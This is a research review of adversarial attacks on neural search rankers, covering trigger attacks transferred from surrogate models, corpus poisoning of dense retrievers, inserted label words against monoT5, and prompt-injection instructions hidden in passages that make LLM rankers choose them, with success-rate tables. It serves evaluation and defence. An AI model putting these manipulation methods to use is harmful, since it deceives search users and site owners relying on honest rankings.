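A better test would be for assessors to grade the relevance of the original and edited passages on the TREC scale from 0 to 3, without knowing which is which. If an edit raises a passage's grade from 0 to 2, the ranker is right to place the passage among others graded 2. If the grade stays at 0 and the passage still overtakes others graded 2, the edit has misled the ranker. Wu and colleagues' annotators assessed grammar, signs of tampering and preserved meaning, but not relevance to the query, and Bigdeli and colleagues relied on automatic measures. Some promotions they count as successful attacks may therefore be deserved.

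## Measuring how far an attack carries over to the target

The most direct way to measure transfer is to rank the edited passages with both the surrogate and the target and compare the results. Liu, Kang and colleagues did this for their trigger method, PAT, using the five lowest-ranked passages for each of 100 TREC 2019 queries. They also tried triggers from a surrogate trained on the results of a ranker other than the target, and from a BERT model trained only on MS MARCO's public labels. The table gives the results for PAT with both of its naturalness constraints. The rates are percentages of 500 passages.

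| Model used to compute the triggers | Model used to test them | Top 50 | Top 100 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate of MiniLM | the same surrogate | 15.6 | 25.8 | 485.7 |
| Surrogate of MiniLM | MiniLM | 10.2 | 15.2 | 373.4 |
| Surrogate of BERT-Large | MiniLM | 3.8 | 6.0 | 268.5 |
| BERT trained on public labels | MiniLM | 2.4 | not given | not given |
| Surrogate of BERT-Large | the same surrogate | 14.2 | 22.0 | 471.5 |
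| Surrogate of BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 14.4 | 21.6 | 417.3 |
| Surrogate of MiniLM | BERT-Large | 13.2 | 19.4 | 316.2 |

The top-100 rate fell from 25.8 per cent on MiniLM's surrogate to 15.2 per cent on MiniLM, but the two figures may not cover the same passages. Inserting the query raised passages on BERT-Large's surrogate by 984.9 places on average, so they must have started at about 986th place or lower. BERT-Large's own bottom five would probably not all rank so low on a surrogate that only partly agrees with it. The researchers therefore seem to have taken passages from the bottom of the ranking produced by whichever model they were testing.

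A tester can avoid this problem by attacking one fixed set of passages and recording each passage's rank on both models before and after the edit. The tester can then also count how many of the triggers that worked on the surrogate worked on the target, which can't be calculated from the two overall rates.

### How much imitation contributes

The paper's most direct evidence that imitation helps is the comparison between triggers from MiniLM's surrogate and triggers from the model trained on public labels. The surrogate's triggers moved 51 passages (10.2 per cent) into MiniLM's top 50, compared with 12 (2.4 per cent) for the other model's. The difference would be more than two standard errors even if the five passages for each query always moved together, leaving only 100 independent trials.

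Most of the benefit of imitation seems to come from copying the target ranker itself. With MiniLM as the target, triggers from a surrogate of MiniLM moved 51 passages into its top 50, compared with 19 for triggers from a surrogate of BERT-Large and 12 for triggers made without any imitation.

When BERT-Large was the target, using triggers from MiniLM's surrogate instead of its own only slightly reduced the number of passages that reached the top 100, from 108 to 97. However, triggers from MiniLM's surrogate raised the rank of only 47.2 per cent of the passages, compared with 93.8 per cent for triggers from BERT-Large's own surrogate. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

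BERT-Large was also easier to attack, even though its surrogate copied it less closely. When Liu, Kang and colleagues dropped both naturalness constraints, 30.0 per cent of passages reached the top 100 on BERT-Large's surrogate and 40.0 per cent on BERT-Large itself. An attack can therefore succeed more often on the target than on the surrogate used to compute the triggers. A high success rate on the target may mean that the surrogate was a good copy, or that the target is vulnerable to any trigger of this kind.

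*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar difference between targets in image search. Altered images transferred between ranking networks, but the network with the better architecture and higher capacity was less susceptible. For text, the results fit ranking quality but not capacity, since MiniLM is smaller than BERT-Large but ranks better.

### The headline figures

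In their introduction, Liu, Kang and colleagues describe the two constraints that make triggers look natural, then report that their trigger raised the rank of nearly 98 per cent of bottom-ranked passages and moved nearly 40 per cent into the top 100. With both constraints applied, the figures were 92.2 and 15.2 per cent on MiniLM, and 93.8 and 21.6 per cent on BERT-Large.

The headline figures match those of less constrained versions of PAT. Without the next-sentence constraint, 97.8 per cent of passages rose on MiniLM. With the fluency constraint also removed, 40.0 per cent reached BERT-Large's top 100, but no version of PAT put more than 33.4 per cent into MiniLM's top 100. No single version achieved both headline figures on either target. The discussion of the results also mistakenly gives PAT's top-100 rate on MiniLM as 20.4 per cent, the figure without the fluency constraint.

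The paper's main claim is that an outsider can manipulate a ranker without being noticed, but the triggers that came close to the headline figures usually looked out of place to annotators.

### Query insertion needs no surrogate

Query insertion avoids the transfer problem because the attacker doesn't use a surrogate ranker. In the tests by Liu, Kang and colleagues, it put 89.8 per cent of bottom-ranked passages into MiniLM's top 100 and 91.2 per cent into BERT-Large's.

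The MiniLM figure needs some caution because the paper gives the same six results for query insertion on MiniLM as on a different BERT ranker, including an average gain of 944.7 places. One set is probably a copying error, but later tests on MiniLM produced similar results. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, the IDEM paper, Chen, He and colleagues inserted queries into 5,000 bottom-ranked passages for 1,000 MS MARCO queries. Of these passages, 47.8 per cent reached the top ten and 78.3 per cent reached the top 50, compared with 81.8 per cent reaching the top 50 in the earlier paper. Among mid-ranked passages, which started between 51st and 100th place, 86.9 per cent reached the top ten.

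Liu, Kang and colleagues reply that spam filters and readers easily detect an inserted query, a claim they tested. They also expect query insertion to become less effective against real search engines whose rankers learn from large query logs, but they did not test this.

Gradient attacks can beat query insertion if the surrogate is good enough and the text doesn't have to sound natural. Chen, He and colleagues tested the trigger attack of Wang, Lyu and Anand (called Brittle-BERT in later papers) with up to 12 tokens and a surrogate trained on 6,837 of MiniLM's rankings. The attack put 61.5 per cent of bottom-ranked passages into the top ten. Query insertion did slightly better on mid-ranked passages, with 86.9 per cent compared with 81.3 per cent.

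An attacker can also do well without a surrogate by having a language model edit the passage. In *EMPRA* (2024), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the query and the passage and told it to make the passage rank high while preserving its content and structure. The edits moved 65.0 per cent of mid-ranked passages and 28.7 per cent of bottom-ranked ones into MiniLM's top ten. The prompt didn't prohibit copying the query, so GPT-4 may have performed a more readable form of query insertion.

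These results give a rough idea of how much rank an attacker loses by leaving out the query. The sentences that Bigdeli and colleagues generated for CRAFT's training could neither include nor answer the query. Query insertion moved a larger share of passages into the top ten than the best of these sentences did, by 25 percentage points for mid-ranked passages and 19 points for bottom-ranked ones. Both experiments used 1,000 randomly chosen MS MARCO development queries, though not necessarily the same ones.

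### The 2026 comparison

Bigdeli and colleagues tested CRAFT and six earlier attacks on MiniLM. On TREC 2019, PAT moved only 0.5 per cent of bottom-ranked passages into the top 50, compared with 10.2 per cent in the original paper. CRAFT with the stronger language model moved 84.1 per cent. The table shows top-10 rates in per cent.

| Attack | MS MARCO, mid-ranked | MS MARCO, bottom | TREC 2019, mid-ranked | TREC 2019, bottom |
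|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| PAT | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9 | 4.2 | 42.1 | 16.1 |
| IDEM | 32.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 | 26.2 |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | 34.5 | 12.2 | 64.8 | 35.0 |
| EMPRA | 43.5 | 10.7 | 78.7 | 44.2 |
| CRAFT, weaker model | 37.0 | 15.3 | 76.1 | 52.0 |
| CRAFT, stronger model | 44.5 | 22.2 | 79.5 | 56.9 |

The results for the 200 queries of TREC 2020 were within about four percentage points of those for TREC 2019. Like CRAFT, most of the earlier attacks did much worse on MS MARCO, so the queries on which CRAFT's original search failed may be difficult for any attack.

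CRAFT's lead over EMPRA depends on the passages' original rank. On mid-ranked passages, the stronger CRAFT model beat EMPRA by 1.0 percentage point on MS MARCO and 0.8 on TREC 2019, and Bigdeli and colleagues don't mark either difference as statistically significant. On bottom-ranked passages, it led by 11.5 and 12.7 points, respectively.

### Why PAT's results fell

The rerun inserted an average of 6.5 tokens per passage, so it probably used triggers of the original length. However, Bigdeli and colleagues don't identify the surrogate when they describe the earlier attacks.

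Chen, He and colleagues showed how much the surrogate matters by attacking the same passages on MiniLM with three different surrogates. One was trained on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries, one on its rankings for 200 queries, and one on Natural Questions, without any rankings from MiniLM. The table shows the percentage of bottom-ranked passages that reached the top 50. The EMPRA results in the middle three columns come from *EMPRA*, which used the same three surrogates, and the last column comes from the 2026 comparison.

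| Attack | 6,837 rankings | 200 rankings | Natural Questions only | 2026, TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 20.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 85.9 | 25.4 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| IDEM | 79.3 | 67.4 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| EMPRA | 87.0 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 74.4 |

For PAT, Brittle-BERT and IDEM, the 2026 results are close to those of the surrogate that was not trained on MiniLM's rankings. This could be a coincidence because the queries are different, but the average gains show a similar pattern. PAT's average gain was 92.9 places with the Natural Questions surrogate and 110.1 in the 2026 rerun, compared with 589.1 with the surrogate trained on 6,837 rankings.

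Brittle-BERT's results on other rankers also suggest that its surrogate had not learned from MiniLM. In the 2026 comparison, Brittle-BERT's triggers put 16.1 per cent of bottom-ranked passages into MiniLM's top ten, 16.5 per cent into DistilRoBERTa's and 19.7 per cent into ELECTRA's. If the surrogate had learned from MiniLM, the triggers should have worked best on MiniLM.

If the earlier attacks did use such a surrogate, the comparison was unequal, because CRAFT had learned from MiniLM's rankings of a very large number of edited passages, while PAT, Brittle-BERT and IDEM had no information about MiniLM. The results would fairly compare what each attack can do with the resources it was given, but they wouldn't show that CRAFT is a better method. On MS MARCO, with the surrogate trained on 6,837 rankings, EMPRA moved 64.9 per cent of bottom-ranked passages into the top ten and Brittle-BERT moved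 61.5 per cent. Both rates are higher than CRAFT's best of 56.9 per cent on TREC 2019, but the three attacks can't be ranked directly because the queries differ.

PRADA did badly with every surrogate, so a poor surrogate can't explain its results.

### Has anyone replicated the original result?

Chen, He and colleagues come closest to replicating the result for PAT. With a surrogate trained on nearly as many rankings as the original, they moved 20.1 per cent of bottom-ranked passages into MiniLM's top 50, about twice the original rate. They allowed triggers of up to 12 tokens, compared with six in the original, which may explain the difference. Their result supports the original claim that PAT's triggers transfer when the surrogate is trained on thousands of the target's rankings.

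Two other papers add no independent support. The results *EMPRA* reports for PAT, PRADA, Brittle-BERT and IDEM match those of Chen, He and colleagues to the last reported digit, so they are almost certainly reused. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023), which builds a set of altered passages for testing detectors, also attacks MiniLM, but it follows Chen, He and colleagues' instructions for training the surrogate.

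*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024), which introduced RL-MARA, reports much stronger results for PAT. Against a BERT ranker on MS MARCO, PAT moved 78.1 per cent of "easy" targets and 18.3 per cent of "hard" ones into the top ten. But the hard targets must have started far above 1,000th place. Moving 18.3 per cent of passages from near 1,000th into the top ten would produce an average gain of about 180 places even if all the others stayed where they were, and the reported average is 60.3. The result therefore can't be compared with those on MiniLM's bottom five.

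Each group that reran PAT was also proposing a competing attack, so it had more reason to tune its own method than to tune PAT. But Chen, He and colleagues got better results from PAT than its inventors did, so there is no sign that they handicapped it. A rerun by a group without a competing method would be more convincing, especially if it used the original surrogate and published every passage's rank.

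### Transfer to other kinds of ranker

Bigdeli and colleagues also tested the edited passages on four other rankers. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA are cross-encoders fine-tuned on MS MARCO, like MiniLM. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is a general-purpose embedding model that they used to rerank candidates without further training. RankZephyr is a language-model reranker with seven billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of TREC 2019 passages from the bottom of MiniLM's list that reached the top ten.

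| Attack | MiniLM | DistilRoBERTa | ELECTRA | Qwen3-Embedding | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| PAT | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Brittle-BERT | 16.1 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| IDEM | 26.2 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | 35.0 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| EMPRA | 44.2 | 43.5 | 45.6 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| CRAFT, weaker model | 52.0 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
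| CRAFT, stronger model | 56.9 | 52.6 | 53.7 | 26.5 | 23.5 |

CRAFT worked almost as well on the other cross-encoders, even though it had learned only from MiniLM's feedback. Some of this transfer may come from the choice of passages. With the stronger model, CRAFT raised passages by an average of 958 places on MiniLM, 731 on DistilRoBERTa and 681 on ELECTRA, but its top-50 rates on the last two were only five or six percentage points lower than on MiniLM. The passages must have started much higher on those two rankers, so they needed to gain fewer places to reach the top 50. Choosing the lowest-ranked passages separately for each ranker would make the starting ranks comparable, but each ranker would then be tested on different passages.

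CRAFT's success rates on Qwen3-Embedding and RankZephyr were less than half of those on MiniLM. They were lower still on MS MARCO, where 4.6 per cent of bottom-ranked passages reached the top ten on Qwen3-Embedding and 5.6 per cent on RankZephyr. Attack-in-the-Chain did better than CRAFT on Qwen3-Embedding, at 6.8 per cent.

Bigdeli and colleagues attribute the weaker results on RankZephyr to language-model rerankers being more robust. The results don't establish this, because the attack was never adapted to RankZephyr. PAT also moved less than 1 per cent of bottom-ranked passages into MiniLM's top 50 in the same comparison, but 20.1 per cent with a better surrogate. Training CRAFT on RankZephyr's rankings and testing it on both rankers would show how much of the difference comes from robustness and how much from poor transfer.

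### What makes an edit transfer

Edits seem to transfer when they use something that many rankers score highly, such as words from the query. In the tests by Liu, Kang and colleagues, query insertion raised passages by an average of 958.0 places on MiniLM's surrogate and 944.7 on MiniLM, a loss of about 1 per cent. PAT with both constraints lost 23 per cent of its average gain, and HotFlip lost 92 per cent, as its gain fell from 150.9 places to 12.0. HotFlip's triggers apparently relied on quirks of the surrogate that MiniLM didn't have.

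The semantic collisions of Song and colleagues transferred just as badly. Liu, Kang and colleagues computed them on a BERT ranker trained on public labels, where collisions without a fluency requirement gained 658.2 places on average. On MiniLM, the same collisions gained only 39.7. Natural-sounding collisions gained slightly less on the BERT ranker (608.3 places) but much more on MiniLM (154.0). Restricting the search to plausible wording may have kept it from exploiting quirks of the BERT ranker. But PAT lost a smaller share of its gain without its constraints than with them, so natural wording doesn't always help an attack transfer.

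Attacks that use the surrogate only to choose among finished sentences depend on it less. IDEM's sentences come from a language model that has the query as input, so most of them are probably related to the query whichever surrogate is used. When Chen, He and colleagues replaced the surrogate trained on 6,837 rankings with the one trained on 200, the share of bottom-ranked passages that IDEM moved into the top 10 fell from 54.3 to 39.6 per cent, while Brittle-BERT's share fell from 61.5 to 9.0 per cent.

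An attacker can also use a surrogate to learn where to put a sentence. IDEM put 83 per cent of its sentences at the start of bottom-ranked passages when the surrogate was trained on 6,837 rankings, 76 per cent when it was trained on 200, and 10 per cent when it was trained only on Natural Questions. Even 200 rankings were evidently enough to reveal that MiniLM gives more weight to the start of a passage, although that surrogate was otherwise a poor copy.

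The usual measures of agreement between a surrogate and its target don't reliably predict which surrogate will work best. The surrogate trained on 200 rankings had a top-10 overlap with MiniLM of 41.0 per cent and a rank-biased overlap of 31.2 per cent. The figures for the Natural Questions surrogate were 27.3 and 37.6 per cent, so each surrogate matched MiniLM better on one measure. PAT and IDEM worked better with the surrogate trained on 200 rankings, while Brittle-BERT worked better with the Natural Questions surrogate.

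A surrogate's own ranking quality is no better a guide to how well its attacks carry over. *EMPRA* compared four surrogates that had not been trained on MiniLM's rankings. The best ranker, with an MRR@10 of 21.0 on MS MARCO, produced the weakest attack, which moved 74.3 per cent of mid-ranked passages into MiniLM's top ten. A model with an MRR@10 of 16.6, lower than BM25's 18.4, moved 84.4 per cent. A tester choosing between surrogates should therefore test a small batch of edits from each surrogate on the target, using queries that are not part of the final test.

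## Testing embedding retrievers and language-model rerankers

Most of the attacks described so far target cross-encoders and tailor each edit to one query. Dense retrievers and language-model rerankers allow other attacks. A dense retriever turns a passage into a vector before any query arrives, so one passage can lie close to many queries. A language-model reranker receives passages in the same prompt as its instructions, so words in a passage can change how the model carries out its task.

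### One passage near many queries

A dense retriever often scores a passage by the dot product of its vector v with the query's vector u. Because v is the same for every query, the passage's average score over n queries simplifies to

(u₁ · v + … + uₙ · v) / n = ū · v

where ū is the average of the query vectors. To score well for the whole group, the passage needs a vector that reaches as far as possible in the direction of ū. This also makes testing cheap. The tester encodes an edited passage once and can then score it for all 6,980 MS MARCO development queries with 6,980 dot products, whereas a cross-encoder would have to run 6,980 times.

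In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe an attack on embedding retrievers that they call corpus poisoning. The attacker adds a few new passages to the collection without changing the existing ones, as anyone can on an open platform such as Wikipedia or Reddit. The researchers grouped training queries with similar vectors into clusters and computed one 50-token passage for each cluster, starting from a random passage in the collection. At each of 5,000 steps, their program picked a random position in the passage and used the HotFlip estimate to shortlist 100 replacement tokens. It then calculated how similar each version was to a batch of 64 queries and kept the most similar one.

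The attack succeeds on a query if at least one adversarial passage reaches the top 20. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the published code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table shows the percentage of held-out queries on which the attack succeeded. NQ stands for Natural Questions.

| Retriever | NQ, 1 passage: original | Rerun | NQ, 50 passages: original | Rerun | MS MARCO, 50 passages: original | Rerun |
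|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 48.4 | 80.9 | 96.0 | 34.9 | 95.3 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 4.7 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 16.3 | 25.6 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 34.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, was by far the easiest retriever to attack. The others were trained on labelled questions and passages and were mostly harder to attack. But with 500 adversarial passages, less than 0.02 per cent of the collection, the original attack succeeded on at least half of the NQ queries for every retriever. Adding 500 passages gives the attacker 500 chances per query, so success rates are comparable only between attacks that add the same number of passages.

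The rerun broadly agrees with the original except on Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas suspect the original figure of 0.5 per cent is a typing error. One typing error can't explain the discrepancy, because their rates were higher than the original ones for all six combinations of dataset and number of passages. The original 80.9 per cent also fits the 81.6 and 79.2 per cent that Zhong and colleagues report for passages of 20 and 100 tokens. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or different settings.

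The MS MARCO results probably come from very few queries. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas list 6,980 test queries, but all five of their results for 50 passages match multiples of 1/43 after rounding, which suggests they used the 43 judged queries of TREC 2019. If so, the drop from 13.9 to 4.7 per cent for DPR-nq is a difference of about four queries.

They also cut the time needed to compute a passage from four hours to 15 minutes, partly by replacing each batch of queries with its average vector. As the equation above shows, this doesn't change the search objective when the score is a dot product. But results for a single passage varied widely. Over five random starting points, the faster version's success rate against Contriever on NQ averaged 73.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points, so one failed run is weak evidence that a retriever is robust.

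### Long vectors and poor transfer

Contriever's vulnerability comes largely from the length of its vectors. A dot product is the cosine multiplied by both vectors' lengths, so a long passage vector can score highly despite a poor match. If the query vector has length 1, a relevant passage vector with length 1.5 and cosine 0.8 scores 1.2, while an adversarial one with length 3 and cosine 0.5 scores 1.5. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of passage vectors at 1.75, the attack's success rate against Contriever on NQ fell from 99.4 to 0.6 per cent. When they gave all the vectors the same length, it fell to zero. A tester should therefore check whether a retriever uses dot products or cosines before trusting a result obtained on another system.

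Long vectors may also explain why the passages work on collections they weren't designed for. Fifty passages computed from NQ queries succeeded on 94.1 per cent of queries in FiQA, a set of financial questions, and 76.1 per cent in SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. The researchers then found the training query most similar to each test query and inserted only the passage that best matched it. Success on SCIDOCS fell to 25.2 per cent, so most of the original success there came from passages computed for other kinds of question.

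The passages hardly transferred to other retrievers. Passages computed on Contriever succeeded on less than 0.5 per cent of queries with Contriever-ms, and on none with retrievers from other families. Li and colleagues also found poor transfer between models. An outside attacker therefore needs access to the retriever itself or a close copy.

The passages are mostly gibberish, but they can include a readable message. Zhong and colleagues put a conspiracy-theory slogan at the beginning and optimised only the tokens after it. Ten such passages succeeded against Contriever on 59.6 per cent of NQ queries, compared with 98.1 per cent for ten passages without the slogan.

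ColBERT, a retriever that stores a vector for every token instead of one per passage, was harder to attack. Fifty passages of 50 tokens succeeded on 11.5 per cent of NQ queries, and the same number of 250-token passages succeeded on 20.1 per cent. BM25 never returned an adversarial passage in its top 20, even when the researchers computed the passages for BM25 itself. In that case, the best passage for a group of queries was a single repeated word such as "what".

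An attacker without sample queries can use passages from the collection instead. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas found that adding adversarial passages equal to 0.01 per cent of the collection (about six passages in FiQA) sometimes reduced retrieval quality, depending on the retriever and the size of the collection.

### Hiding a document from an unknown retriever

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, assume an attacker with much less information. This attacker doesn't know the retriever, the users' queries or the rest of the collection, and can't query the retriever. They can only read a document and add about ten tokens to the end, aiming to hide it from people for whom it is relevant. Demotion is practical on wikis and forums because anyone can edit a page or post a reply.

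In the attack, a language model first writes queries that the document could answer. The attack then alternates between two searches on a surrogate, a Qwen1.5 model with four billion parameters. One changes the added suffix to make the document less similar to the closest query, and the other changes the queries to bring them closer again. The suffix must therefore work against queries that are repeatedly adjusted to counter it. It transferred better when the researchers measured similarity with the surrogate's word embeddings instead of its final vectors. The search took about 23 seconds per document.

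The researchers tested the suffixes on seven retrievers and four collections of 50,000 to 62,000 documents from BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult questions. They added one suffix to every relevant document. The table shows the average percentage of relevant documents that each retriever placed in its top 50.

| Retriever | Before | After | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2 | 37.5 | 6.7 |
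| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 35.4 | 4.2 |
| Jina-Embeddings-v3 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 2.6 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9 | 39.9 | 2.0 |
| Granite-Embedding-R2 | 33.4 | 32.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3 | 32.9 | 0.4 |

The largest drop was on a bigger model from the surrogate's own family, so it is the weakest evidence of how the attack works on an unknown retriever. On the other six, the suffixes hid few documents. The main comparison also lacks a random suffix of the same length, so it can't show how much of a two-point drop comes from adding any ten unusual tokens. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Embedding may have been trained to resist such insertions, but they give no direct evidence. CRAFT's sentences also transferred poorly to Qwen3-Embedding.

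In one comparison attack, the researchers gave a language model the real query and asked it for tokens that would lower the document's rank. But with these tokens, Qwen1.5-7B placed more of the relevant documents in its top 50: 49.4 per cent, up from 44.2 per cent. The researchers suspect that the language model wrote words related to the query despite the request.

Li, Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the transfer. Retrievers group texts on the same topic together, so they argue that a document that leaves its group on the surrogate should probably leave it on the target. However, the proof applies a probability defined for ordinary off-topic texts to an on-topic document with a few strange tokens. The experimental check gives weaker support. Among documents that the suffix had moved away from the real query on the surrogate, 59 to 80 per cent also moved away on the target,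 depending on the collection. Only 1 to 8 per cent moved by 0.05 or more in similarity.

A reranker can't restore documents lost in the first stage, so testers should measure first-stage recall separately. The results don't show that the method can also promote documents. In one small test, the researchers reversed the attack to try to promote a document unrelated to the queries. The share of queries with that document in the top 50 rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, a gain of less than one query out of 103.

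### Words from the reranker's prompt

monoT5 is a reranker built on T5, a language model that reads a text and writes another. Its prompt contains the query and one passage, each with a label, and ends with the word "relevant" and a colon. The model's score is the probability that the next word is "true". Because the passage is part of the prompt, an attacker can add words that resemble the labels or the expected answer without knowing the query.

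In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a question about how long fleas live and a passage advertising flea remedies. monoT5 gave the passage a relevance probability of 0.11, which rose to 0.46 when they repeated "true" in front of it. They then inserted various words one to five times at the start, the end or random positions in the top 1,000 BM25 passages for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries.

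The flea example was unusual, as "true" generally did little to raise passages. The label word, "relevant", worked much better on some versions of the model. Five copies of it with a colon, placed at the start, raised TREC 2019 passages by an average of 63.6 places on the base version of monoT5 and 14.8 on the large version. On the largest version, with three billion parameters, no placement of "relevant" raised passages on average, but the word "important" raised them by 42.3 places.

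monoT5 doesn't seem to take the inserted verdict literally. On the base version, "relevant: false" raised passages by 47.4 places, compared with 31.1 for "relevant: true". The control words also had a strong effect. Five copies of "information" with a colon gained 111.7 places on the small version, whereas "relevant" gained only 12.8. The control copied the prompt's format of a word followed by a colon, and the model may have responded to that format. A tester who tried only words from the prompt would have missed the most effective insertion on this version.

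These figures are averages over the whole candidate list and use the most effective position and number of repetitions for each word. Passages that were already near the top moved less. Parry and colleagues also had language models rewrite passages or add a summary sentence containing words such as "relevant" and "true". In lists of 100, this raised passages by at most about three places on average, but the resulting text looks more natural than repeated labels.

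The inserted words also affected some rankers that don't use a prompt, though generally less. BERT-based models were affected more by words at the end of a passage, and monoT5 by words at the start. The words never improved a passage's BM25 score, because they weren't in the queries and made the passage longer. An attacker who adds too many could therefore push the passage out of the candidates.

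### Instructions inside passages

Language models trained to follow instructions may also follow instructions in a passage they are ranking. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues. The paper tests two kinds of inserted text. A selection instruction tells the model to choose the passage that contains it, and a criteria instruction redefines relevance so that this passage fits.

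The researchers used three ranking formats. In pairwise ranking, the model chooses the better of two passages. In setwise ranking, it picks the best of several, and in listwise ranking, it puts the whole list in order. Both of these used four passages. The researchers first ran each trial without an attack, then added the instruction to a passage that the model hadn't put first. They counted a success if the model then put that passage first. The table shows success rates in per cent on TREC 2019, with the instruction at the end of the passage. It omits selection instructions in the listwise format because the original wording contained an error, and the corrected version isn't comparable with the other formats.

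| Model | Selection, pairwise | Selection, setwise | Criteria, pairwise | Criteria, setwise | Criteria, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 5.3 | no valid output |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 73.0 | 3.3 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 87.2 | 8.0 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 94.9 | 70.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
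| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Setwise ranking was the most consistently vulnerable format. Listwise ranking protected some of the smaller models from criteria instructions, but not the larger ones. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, possibly because they are better at following instructions. One of the exceptions was Qwen3-0.6B, which is smaller than any model in the table but followed pairwise criteria instructions in 75.3 per cent of trials, compared with 3.3 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B.

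The Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models are decoder-only, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Flan-T5 has an encoder that relates all parts of the input to one another before a decoder writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design makes it robust. But Flan-T5 is the only encoder-decoder family they tested, and it also differs in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design. monoT5 is also an encoder-decoder, yet inserting single words moved passages many places in its rankings, so resistance to instructions doesn't imply resistance to other insertions.

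A low attack success rate can also come from a model that barely works as a ranker. The rate for Gemma-3-1B averaged only 8.3 per cent across the formats and instructions, but its NDCG@10 without any attack was 23.3, compared with 50.6 for BM25. Flan-T5-XL scored 69.5, so its low success rate is better evidence that it resists the attacks.

To measure the damage to a full ranking, the researchers added instructions to every passage labelled irrelevant, then had 15 models rerank the top 100 BM25 passages in the setwise format. For the 12 models other than Gemma-3-1B and the two versions of Flan-T5, average NDCG@10 fell from 69.1 to 23.5, far below BM25's score, while the Flan-T5 models' scores did not fall.

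This is a stress test, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions are unlikely in practice. An attacker would have to know which passages are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. A more realistic test would be to edit a single passage in each list and record its new rank. Editing two or three passages in the same list would also show what happens when several site owners use the same method.

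Instructions at the end of a passage reduced NDCG@10 more than instructions at the start on 14 of the 15 models, whereas triggers for BERT cross-encoders usually work best at the start. The attacks also succeeded more often in collections with short documents, perhaps because the instruction makes up a larger share of the text. The number of relevance grades in each collection may also have affected the success rates.

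### Optimised tokens compared with instructions

Two methods from 2025 compute the inserted text instead of relying on text written by hand. StealthRank, by Tang and colleagues, is energy-based, meaning it combines its goals into one number and searches for text that lowers it. The other is the two-stage gradient search in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, described earlier. Both are designed to produce fluent text that raises a passage's rank without attracting attention. According to Yin and colleagues, such methods can produce natural text that transfers between models, but they often need a complicated search or access to the model's parameters.

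Yin and colleagues didn't run either method, so their results can't show which approach is stronger. They do show that optimisation could improve only slightly on instructions against the largest models. Instructions also worked on GPT-4.1-mini, whose parameters aren't public. Optimised text could still be more useful against a model like Flan-T5, on which instructions usually fail.

The main advantage of optimisation is probably that the text is harder to notice. A sentence addressed to a ranking model looks out of place to any reader, while a fluent product description might not. Avoiding obvious instructions may reduce the gain in rank, as the naturalness constraints did for PAT. To measure this trade-off, a tester could apply both methods to the same passages with the same number of added tokens, then compare the new ranks and ask annotators which texts they find suspicious. The tester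 should also record any queries and parameter access that the optimisation needed.

### Which tests to run

The table below lists suggested tests for four types of ranker. The two right-hand columns separate models that score one passage per prompt, such as monoT5, from models that compare several passages per prompt.

| Test | Cross-encoder | Dense retriever | One passage per prompt | Several passages per prompt |
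|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query insertion and random tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edits computed for one query | Yes | Yes, with a new passage vector | Yes | Yes, with a search adapted to the model |
| New passages computed for many queries | Lower priority | Yes, with several random starts | Lower priority | Lower priority |
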